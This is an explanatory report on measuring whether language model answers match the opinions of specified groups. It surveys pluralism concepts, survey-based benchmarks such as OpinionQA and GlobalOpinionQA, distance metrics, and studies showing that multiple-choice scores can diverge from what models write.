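# Evaluating Free-Form Language Model Answers Against the Preferences of Groups

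## What does it mean for a model's answers to fit a group?

Group preference alignment means making a language model's answers fit the views or preferences of a specified group of people, such as the citizens of a country or the supporters of a party. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most people who use a chatbot type a question and read a free-form answer, which the model writes in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options. Free-form answers range from a sentence to several paragraphs, and those of a paragraph or more are called "long-form". To check whether such an answer fits a group, an evaluator must first decide who counts as part of the group and what it means for an answer to fit them.

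### How raters shape a chat model

A language model first learns to predict what might come next on a web page, which is often of little use to someone with a question. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate these examples. Contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors were raters, meaning people who judge model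 answers for an evaluation or a dataset.

The roughly 40 raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were given to only one rater to save money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that using several raters per comparison would have helped show where they disagreed, and that following the average rater's preferences may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority. They also suggested training models that could take on the preferences of particular groups.

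The mathematics of the reward model explains why pooled ratings hide disagreement. Each answer receives one number u, its utility, and the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry–Luce model) is that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

There is one u for everybody, so a disagreement between two raters counts as noise around a shared value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treated the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the judgement but is not given to the reward model. They proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives when a random rater compares them. In their hypothetical example, most customers of a chatbot for college applicants come from high-income families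 and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of raters, information about the grant loses four comparisons in five and the chatbot learns to leave it out. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much is at stake, so a slight convenience for the majority can decide the ranking even when the minority needs the information to pay for college.

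*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that any training objective of this kind amounts to a voting rule, and that the Borda rule can fail to choose an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model can write an unlimited number of answers.

Keeping only the winning answer also loses information. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted two or more of the answers, so keeping one winner would discard the others. That share is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and random acceptance at that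 rate would give the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. It cannot show which groups accepted which answers, because the researchers assigned participants to prompts at random, without regard to background.

### Whose judgement counts

Researchers use the word "group" loosely. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presents a method for adapting a model to a group from a few examples of the group's preferences, and it counts any collection of agents as a group, even a single persona. In this report, a group is a set of people that someone can specify and, at least in principle, ask.

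The human reference is the set of people whose judgements define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts human references into three kinds: whole populations, countries or regions that a study compares or conditions on, and subgroups defined by one or more social or demographic attributes. The choice matters even within one dataset, because a model can match the national average on a questionnaire and miss the average of respondents under 30, or the reverse.

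Raters and the human reference need not be the same people. Ratings from forty contractors can show a developer what those contractors prefer. To find out whether their judgements also hold for another group, such as Nigerian Catholics, someone has to ask members of that group.

### Three kinds of pluralism

After deciding whose preferences count, an evaluator must decide what the model should do when those people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three possibilities, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrated with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose residents hold three positions: expand broadly (A), expand with exemptions (B), or keep current access (C).

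**Overton pluralism** means that one answer covers the range of views that people reasonably hold. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues counted an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On car-free streets, the model would set out A, B and C in one reply. To test this, an evaluator needs a set of views that residents have put forward or endorsed. The evaluator has to check both whether the reply covers those views and whether it adds others, since a model could cover all three positions by listing fifteen, twelve of which no resident holds. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance, where the reply presents a fringe claim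 as equal to a well-supported one.

**Steerable pluralism** means that the model answers faithfully from a perspective or group it is told to represent. In the example of Wu and Bodhwani, the model is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and a careful reader can check whether its answer does so. If the model is instead told to answer as people with limited mobility would, the evaluator needs those people to judge the answer, and they may well disagree. One may depend on driving to the door, while another wants parked cars off the pavement. A change in the model's answer is weak evidence that it represents the group, because the model may have picked up a stereotype from the label. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the answers given with and without the instruction, and check whether the instruction brings the model closer to what members of the group actually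 think.

**Distributional pluralism** means that, over many answers, a model gives each view in proportion to the share of the population that holds it. If 50% of residents favour A, 30% B and 20% C, the model should favour A in about 500 of 1,000 answers. Testing this requires the frequency of each view in a representative sample of the population. The aim is sensible for simulating public opinion or trying out a questionnaire, but odd for an adviser, because each user sees only one answer and one in five would hear only the case for C. Sorensen and colleagues also pointed out that such a model would voice harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

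A gain in one kind of pluralism can come with a loss in another. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions. They drew five answers per question from each version and used GPT-4 to sort the answers by stance. The base version mostly answered "yes" or "no" and varied between samples, whereas the chat version mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. Further training had lowered distributional pluralism and raised Overton pluralism. The models are old, so the result doesn't show how current chatbots behave, although *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the view that long conversational answers tend to include several perspectives.

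Any of the three objectives can in principle be combined with any human reference, but researchers have not studied all the combinations equally. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both their objective and their reference clearly enough to classify, and none of them tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

### The formal target

Distributional pluralism has the most exact definition of the three. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

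P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g).

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer to it, and g is the declared reference, e.g. "residents of this city aged 65 and over". The vertical bar means "given", and ≈ means "approximately equal". P_M(y | x, g) is the probability that the model M gives answer y to question x when it represents g, and P_H(y | x, g) is the share of the humans H in that reference who give answer y. P_H is estimated from a sample, so a model that matched the measured percentages exactly would partly be matching sampling error.

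If g runs over non-overlapping groups that together make up the population, the population's distribution is the average of the group distributions, weighted by each group's share of the population. A model that fits every group therefore fits the population, provided that its answers are combined with the same weights. But a model can also fit the population without fitting the groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and the model gives each group the other's preferences, so its average matches the population's even though it is wrong about both groups.

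| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups pooled | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model shares for each option. For Group 1 the differences are 0.6 on option A and 0.6 on option B, so the error is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. This means that 60% of the model's answers for that group would have to move to the other option. For the pooled population, half of Group 1's 80% plus half of Group 2's 20% is 50%. The model's pooled share is also 50%, so the error is zero. The numbers are invented and don't measure how often real models fail in this way, but they show that a model can fit a population perfectly and still fit every group in it badly.

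The obvious remedy is to report results group by group. Finer groups can reveal real differences, but their smaller samples can also produce apparent differences by chance. Splitting a survey of 1,000 people by two genders, five age bands and four religions leaves an average of 25 respondents per cell. In a cell of that size, a measured share of 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

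### Groups, individuals and good answers

Fitting a group is a different task from personalisation, which means fitting one user. A model that reproduces Group 1's 80/20 split by drawing its answer at random for each member agrees with members 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always answers A agrees with 80% of members, but it misrepresents the group by leaving out the minority's answer. Neither model uses information about individual members. Zhao and colleagues faced the same difference when they extended their method from groups to individual survey respondents. Each respondent had picked a single option, so the researchers replaced their measure of distance between distributions with plain accuracy.

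Papers disagree on whether personalisation counts as fitting a group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats it as steerable pluralism with a group of one. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement among many. Separating the two is more useful for evaluation, since testing personalisation requires repeated observations of the same person, while testing fit to a group requires a sample of its members. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and rejects groups as the unit altogether. It argues that averaging suppresses minority views, and that someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style is badly served on all three at once. This objection applies to the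 average of a subgroup as much as to that of a nation, but it is weaker when a user asks about the group itself, such as how pensioners in a city see a traffic plan.

Fit to a group also differs from general answer quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors whose ratings had not been used in training preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters did. Much of what people like in an answer, such as following the instruction, is widely shared, so a high rating from a group's members may mean that the answer reflects their views, or only that it is clear and well organised. Some members may even prefer a fair account of the opposing case to an answer that repeats their own opinion. Quality and fit can also conflict. Zhao and colleagues warned that fitting a model to a group's preferences may make it less helpful or more harmful if the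 group prefers such answers. An evaluation therefore has to measure quality and group fit separately.

### From a ticked box to a paragraph

All of this assumes that we can identify y. In a survey, respondents do this by choosing an option. For each survey question, Zhao and colleagues treated every option as a possible answer and used the share of the group that chose it as the target, so the shares for one question add up to 1. The model's probabilities for the same options can then go straight into the formula.

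Free-form answers have no predefined y. Two replies about car-free streets will hardly ever match word for word, so counting identical texts is uninformative. In most cases, nobody has asked a sample of residents to write a paragraph on the question either. Sorensen and colleagues noted that for many open-ended queries it is unclear whether any data on the frequency of responses exist. Suppose the model recommends closing the centre to cars at weekends, exempts delivery vans and doubts that the city can afford more. An evaluator could classify this answer as B, although a resident who ticked C might agree with more of it than one who ticked A. Or the evaluator could drop the categories and ask residents whether the paragraph represents their views. This replaces a count of opinions with a set of judgements about one text, and requires new raters for every new answer. Zhao and colleagues tested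 their method on multiple-choice questions and left long-form answers to future work, citing the complexity of judging open-ended answers and the expense of human labels.

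## How do multiple-choice surveys measure fit to a group?

Survey-style evaluation compares a model's choices among fixed options with those of survey respondents. It avoids classifying free-form answers, because the model and the respondents choose from the same short list. An opinion match is any score of how close the two sets of choices are. Researchers usually take both the questions and the human answers from existing polls. Two datasets built this way in 2023 are OpinionQA, which covers groups within the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA, which covers countries.

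### From a poll to two sets of shares

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects such as guns, automation and family life. Each poll had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, whom the researchers sorted into 60 groups by traits such as age, religion, income and party. Pew often asks a question in open form first and uses people's replies to choose the answer options, so the options already condense free-form answers. The researchers kept Pew's wording where they could. But the models were given each question on its own, so the researchers rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

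The next step is to compute the share of each group that chose each option. Pew gives every respondent a weight to correct for some kinds of people being less likely to be sampled or to reply. A group's share for an option is the total weight of the members who chose it, divided by the total weight of all members who answered.

To get the model's shares, researchers give it a prompt that lists the options with letters and stops where the answer should begin. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters. Suppose A gets 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05, while the remaining 0.40 is spread over other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.60, gives shares of 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. This rescaling ignores the probability on other tokens, which can be large. Santurkar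 and colleagues considered it acceptable that the letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, so a model could put most of its probability elsewhere.

To test how well a model can represent a particular group, the researchers added a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with given characteristics. They tried three versions: an earlier survey question answered with the group's label, a short self-description, and a direct request to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. For each question, they kept whichever version brought the model closest to the group. The score therefore overstates how well the model would match the group on a new question, because there would be no human answers to use in picking the best version.

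### Measuring the distance

Most of Pew's options have an order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". If every respondent answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be nearly right, and one that always answered "not at all" would be as wrong as possible. Total variation distance gives both models an error of 1, since all of their answers would have to move to another option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers would have to move. It numbers the options from 1 to N and measures the smallest total movement, in steps, that turns one distribution into the other. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals:

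W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(N−1) − F_Q(N−1)|.

Here F_P(k) is the share of P that falls on the first k options. Suppose a poll asks how much people trust their local council, and the group and the model answer as follows.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group, running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
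| Model, running total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.8, so the model's answers would have to move an average of 0.8 steps towards distrust. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3 steps, so dividing by 3 gives 0.27. Subtracting this from 1 gives an opinion match of 0.73 on this question, and OpinionQA reports the average over all questions.

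A score of 0.73 is poor, because giving every option 25% would score 0.87 on the same question without any knowledge of the group. An opinion match therefore needs a baseline. Zhao and colleagues ran two models from 2023 on OpinionQA. Alpaca 7B scored about the same as a uniform guess, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored lower. Santurkar and colleagues used people as their baseline, and found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the nine models they tested. That result covers only models from 2022 or earlier.

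Many survey questions have options without an order, such as whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. For these, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the Jensen–Shannon distance. It compares both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / M(y)).

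The sum runs over the options y, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution departs from M. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no options in common. In the council example, M is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and the distance is 0.35. Some papers leave out the square root and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.12 here. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.29 and the divergence is 0.09. The same pair of distributions can therefore have four different "Jensen–Shannon" values, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they used.

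No single distance shows every kind of error. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a subgroup choose the first answer, 20% the second and 10% the third, while the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model leaves out an answer that one in ten of the subgroup chose. A test meant to protect minority views should report such omissions separately.

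### The same method across countries

GlobalOpinionQA applies this method to 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on people's beliefs. Each group is a country, and its share for an option is the fraction of its respondents who chose that option. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that this averages over disagreement within each country.

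"Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models" tested one of Anthropic's models in three ways: with the plain question, with a request to answer as someone from a given country, and with the question translated into another language. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country moved the model's answers closer to those of respondents there. Translating the question did not have this effect, and answers to questions in Russian were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

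An average score can hide large errors on individual questions. About 31% of Russian respondents called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model by default gave this option 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave it 73.9%. The error on this option grew from about 30 percentage points to 43, even though naming the country improved the fit overall. The model also gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russian respondents had chosen. Its answers reflected a stereotype of Russians as conservative and missed how divided they were on this question. The model is from 2023, so the figures don't describe current systems, but researchers can look for the same error in any model by checking individual questions.

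### Reading a distribution off a model

So far the model's shares have come from the probabilities of the answer letters, but a researcher can obtain them in at least two other ways. One is to ask the model to write a series of simulated answers, such as "ABBBA", and count the letters. Another is to ask it to state the percentages directly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that these methods can give very different results for the same model.

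In the first test, the prompt gave a biased coin's probability of landing heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model had all the information it needed to give "H" the stated probability, but its actual letter probabilities were far off. When the model instead wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages, the results were much closer to the true values.

The researchers then used questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, along with a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers when the prompt named a group, with or without examples of that group's answers to similar questions.

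| How the shares were obtained | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 |
| Letter probabilities, flattened | 0.273 |
| Sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Percentages stated by the model | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every option, no model | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did much worse than a uniform guess when judged by its letter probabilities, but better when judged by either of the other two methods. The flattened version uses temperature scaling, which makes an overconfident distribution less extreme without changing the order of the options. It halved GPT-4's error but barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469. Some of the extreme opinions in earlier results may therefore come from how researchers measured the models' opinions. Santurkar and colleagues had found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, typically gave a single option more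 than 99% of the probability.

Stated percentages have the lowest error, but they don't suit every purpose. A model that writes "45% of Democrats would choose C" is describing Democrats, whereas distributional pluralism concerns how often the model itself gives each answer. Meister and colleagues found that models were better at describing a group's answers than at simulating them in the right proportions. For Anthropic's Opus, the error was 44% higher with the 30-answer sequence than with stated percentages. Even in that sequence, the model can use its earlier letters to adjust the balance. It could not do this across thirty separate conversations, so their results would approximate the letter probabilities instead.

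These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the errors may be quite different in size today. The choice of method still matters, and Wu and Bodhwani advise against treating the three methods as interchangeable. They recommend reporting the order of the options, the prompt format, the temperature and the number of samples. Without these details, a difference between two published scores may come from the measurement rather than the models.

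### A case study: Group Preference Optimization

Group Preference Optimization, which Zhao and colleagues tested on these datasets, adapts a language model to a group from a few examples. It adds a small neural network, called the preference module, to the language model. The language model first turns each question, paired with one of its options, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The module receives some of these embeddings, along with the share of a group that chose each option, and learns to predict the group's shares on other questions. Training repeats this for many groups, so the module learns which opinions tend to go together. It can then make predictions for a group that was not in its training data, without further training.

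For the US test, Zhao and colleagues used 22 groups and 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups often disagree. For the international test, they used 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained the module on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. They gave it 15 examples per group with Alpaca 7B and 20 with Llama 2 13B Chat. On average, its opinion match was 7.1% higher than that of the next-best method for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. The module's input did not include the groups' names. In one comparison, adding a description of the group lowered its score from 0.946 to 0.926, perhaps because so small a network has not learned what the labels mean.

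Zhao and colleagues chose surveys because open-ended answers are complex and costly to judge, and because multiple-choice answers have a standard format with less ambiguity and noise. The language model supplied embeddings and the module predicted poll results. Since the test involved no written answers, the gains do not show whether the method would work on them. For longer text, the researchers suggested that the language model could write several answers and the module could pick the one the group was most likely to prefer. To learn to predict these preferences, the module would need group members' ratings of written answers, which polls do not contain.

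### Why researchers still use surveys

Multiple-choice surveys are attractive mainly because someone else has already paid for the human answers. The 15 polls behind OpinionQA contain about 80,000 completed questionnaires. Researchers can automatically test a new model on the same questions and compare the results with earlier ones, whereas free-form answers need new human labels, so the cost grows with every model and every group.

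Polls also use known sampling methods. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen US addresses and provides tablets to some households without internet access, so the respondents resemble the population much more closely than a few dozen contractors do. The sampling error is simple to calculate too. In the smallest of the 15 polls, with 2,524 respondents, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point before weighting.

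*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a country's opinions without training on survey answers. The method always considers age and gender, and has a language model choose which of education, religion and ethnicity also matter for the question. It uses public population statistics to combine these traits into demographic groups, then has a model write several different perspectives for each group. It still relies on letter probabilities, which it reads for every perspective and averages, first within each group and then across groups.

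They tested the method on 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, and separately on VITAL, a set of questions about health and the environment on which people disagree. VITAL is a subset of GlobalOpinionQA, so the two results do not independently confirm each other. With four openly available models, the method reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance by between 8.4% and 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier approach that combines several models trained on texts from different communities. The conclusions also held under a version of the Wasserstein distance.

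Another result from this study raises doubts about whether the simulated groups resemble real ones. Counting every group equally gave a slightly better fit than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population. With the Phi-3.5 model, for example, the distance on GlobalOpinionQA was 0.267 with equal counting and 0.275 with weighting. Weighting should have helped if the simulated groups had answered like the real ones and the population shares had been accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the error tended to be larger for groups with more weight. The estimated population shares were also rough, because they were calculated as if traits such as religion and education were independent of each other. A method can therefore get closer to a national distribution even when it is doubtful that its simulated groups resemble real ones.

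Researchers also use the same polls to test whether a model can predict a group's most common answer. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) describes models trained to reason in writing before making this prediction on OpinionQA. The training reward was 1 for picking the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and the best model reached 72.3% accuracy. In the council example, the correct answer would be "not much", although 60% of the group chose something else. This scoring treats a group that splits 51 to 49 the same as one that splits 95 to 5. Santurkar and colleagues warned about this problem in 2023, when they found that text-davinci-003 could look very representative of Democrats by this standard while missing most of the disagreement among them.

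SubPOP, a more recent dataset, also contains subgroups' answers, and researchers have used it to train models to reproduce the whole distribution of answers rather than the majority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani caution that datasets with different names may draw on the same surveys. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another may therefore have already seen some of the test questions, so researchers need to check for overlap.

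Training on these datasets goes against the advice of Santurkar and colleagues, who described OpinionQA as a probe for finding whose views a model misrepresents and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately. They noted that a higher score isn't always desirable, for instance when a group holds racist views, and that a model's default answers can't match both of two groups that disagree.

### Limits of the surveys themselves

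Even a large poll may include few members of a small group. In a poll of 2,524 people, a group that makes up 2% of the sample has about 50 respondents. The resulting sampling error inflates the measured distances. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 random draws from a true distribution differ from it by a total variation distance of 0.115 on average. They used this to show how precise a sequence of 30 simulated answers could be, but the same applies to 30 human respondents. A model that matched the group's true opinions perfectly would still appear to have an error of roughly that size. Averaging over more questions wouldn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and can't cancel out. It should affect the ranking of models less than their absolute scores, since all the models are compared with the same sample.

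Coverage is uneven too. The version of GlobalOpinionQA that Wu and colleagues used has 2,088 questions and 131 countries, but it includes only 28,763 question-country pairs, about a tenth of those possible. Two countries' average scores may therefore come from largely different questions, and one set may be easier. Zhao and colleagues used 2,554 questions and 14 countries, so their averages are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

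Poll results also become outdated. OpinionQA's most recent answers are from July 2021, and it includes questions about restrictions during the coronavirus outbreak and about what had changed since Donald Trump was elected. A model that perfectly matched American opinion in 2026 would score lower on questions where opinion has shifted. The published results may also be in newer models' training data, so a good score could partly reflect memorization.

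Survey weights can change the answer shares that a model is compared with. OpinionQA uses Pew's weights, while the formula Durmus and colleagues give for GlobalOpinionQA counts every respondent equally. If older people were more likely to take part in a country's survey, the unweighted shares would lean towards their views, and a model could score well by leaning the same way. Researchers can check for this effect by repeating the comparison with different weights, as Wu and Bodhwani suggest.

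The order of the options affects both people and models. Pew keeps options on a scale in order because the order carries information, so any effect it has on respondents remains in the data. When Santurkar and colleagues changed the order for the models, the scores moved slightly but the overall patterns held. They also left refusals out of the distance calculation, since "refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". This had little effect on the human results because only about 1.5% of the answers were refusals. Although developers often train chat models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, the models in this study rarely refused when given options. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the opinions they measured would also appear in conversation.

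## Do multiple-choice results predict what a model writes?

A good survey score could mislead about a chatbot in three ways. The model may take a different stance when it writes than when it picks an option. It may keep the stance but leave out or distort the points that matter to the group. Training it to match survey answers may also change how it behaves on other prompts, which the survey score does not measure.

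### Forced choices and written opinions

In an influential study of the first problem, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers found 12 earlier papers that used this test on language models, and 10 of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

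When the prompt did not force a choice, the ten models in the study often gave no valid answer. Four never gave one, and even the best result, from a version of Mistral 7B, was valid answers to only 76% of the statements. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The questionnaire has no way to record neutrality, although it is a legitimate position.

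The researchers then made the instructions more forceful. In the strongest version, they told the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless it picked an option. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while at least 81% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The instruction therefore partly determines which models a study can score.

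To compare multiple-choice and written answers, the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They asked each multiple-choice question in ten wordings. They also wrote ten open prompts, such as a request for a blog post about the statement, and told the model to take a clear stance for or against it. GPT-4 sorted the texts by stance, and its labels matched human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed in most of the multiple-choice versions and disagreed in most of the written ones. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

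Sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain the changes between formats. Rewording the multiple-choice question did produce contradictory answers on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral, but one contradiction among ten wordings was enough for a statement to count. A change between formats counted only if most answers in one format contradicted most answers in the other. Random variation would also have produced some changes from disagreement to agreement.

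One possible cause is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in human surveys. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that uses survey items to look for authoritarian attitudes in models, warns that models may also tend to agree. The experiment cannot show whether acquiescence bias is the cause, because the written prompts may have had a bias of their own. In the sample that people labelled, 79% of the written answers disagreed with the statement.

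Röttger and colleagues also reported that the written answers were more right-leaning and more libertarian. This shift could come from which statements the model changed its answers to, without any general change in ideology. If a model moves from agreement to disagreement, the political direction depends on the statement. Disagreeing with "the rich are too highly taxed" moves the model to the left, and disagreeing with a statement in favour of regulation moves it to the right.

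Written answers were not fully stable either. Across the ten open prompts, GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other on 13 statements and Mistral's on 10. The researchers recommended testing the prompts people are likely to use in a specific application and limiting claims to that application.

### The likeliest letter and the written choice

A multiple-choice score may not reflect what a model writes, even in reply to the same multiple-choice question. Researchers often take the model's choice to be the option letter with the highest probability of starting its reply. But a chat model may start with "Sure" or decline to answer, so that letter can differ from the answer it writes.

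Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They gave six chat models of the time 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each in ten different option orders, and trained a classifier to identify the option in the written reply. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, the letter and the reply differed in up to 66.2% of cases. For the largest, with 70 billion, the figure was as low as 13.3%. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

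Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since the smallest model declined about half of the questions under some instructions. The prompt's format caused others. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", the letter probabilities of the largest Llama 2 model favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written choices were spread more evenly. When the instructions left out the sample and told the model to start with a single letter, the probabilities favoured C 32% of the time.

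For five of the six models, the written choice also changed less when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) confirmed that written choices are more robust, except where the letter and the text already agree. An evaluator can avoid this error by reading the reply instead of the letter probabilities. But a reply to a multiple-choice prompt does not show what the model would write if the prompt had no options. Röttger and colleagues compared answers under those two conditions.

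### Evidence that larger models are more consistent

Other evidence from 2024 is more favourable to surveys. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics in four languages. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them. The study measured whether a model's stance stayed the same across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open answers. It concluded that large models (at least 34 billion parameters) were relatively consistent on all four.

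The inconsistency measure is a version of the Jensen–Shannon distance for several distributions at once. With two possible stances, it runs from 0 for identical answers to about 0.46 for a complete reversal. Across related questions on US topics, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and 84 human participants averaged 0.29, so the model was more consistent than the people. Llama 3's scores varied widely by topic, with about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

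Open answers were usually somewhat less consistent than multiple-choice ones. Yi and Stability were 27% and 57% more consistent across related questions when they had options to choose from, although Llama 2 was 20% less consistent. These percentages compare a model's consistency within each format. A model could be equally consistent in both formats and still support euthanasia in one and oppose it in the other, so comparing its answers directly between formats is more relevant. Moore and colleagues had no human baseline for that comparison, partly because few participants were willing to write open answers.

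The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If a model completely reversed its stance on a third of the questions and kept it on the rest, its average would be about 0.15 (a third of 0.46). That looks low on this scale, but Röttger and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a serious failure. Moore and colleagues also included uncontroversial topics such as national parks, on which chat models were more consistent, and they asked questions, whereas the Political Compass Test presents statements to agree or disagree with. Model size probably matters too, since one of the two models Röttger and colleagues compared across formats had only 7 billion parameters. All of these models are now old, and neither study shows how often current ones change their stance.

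### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Later work relies more on realistic prompts. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) collected prompts that people had sent to chatbots and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as "write a blog about" followed by the issue. Combining every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue gave 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran 636,000 of these on eight models from 2024 and had a language model rate each text on a five-point scale, from only positive about the issue to only negative.

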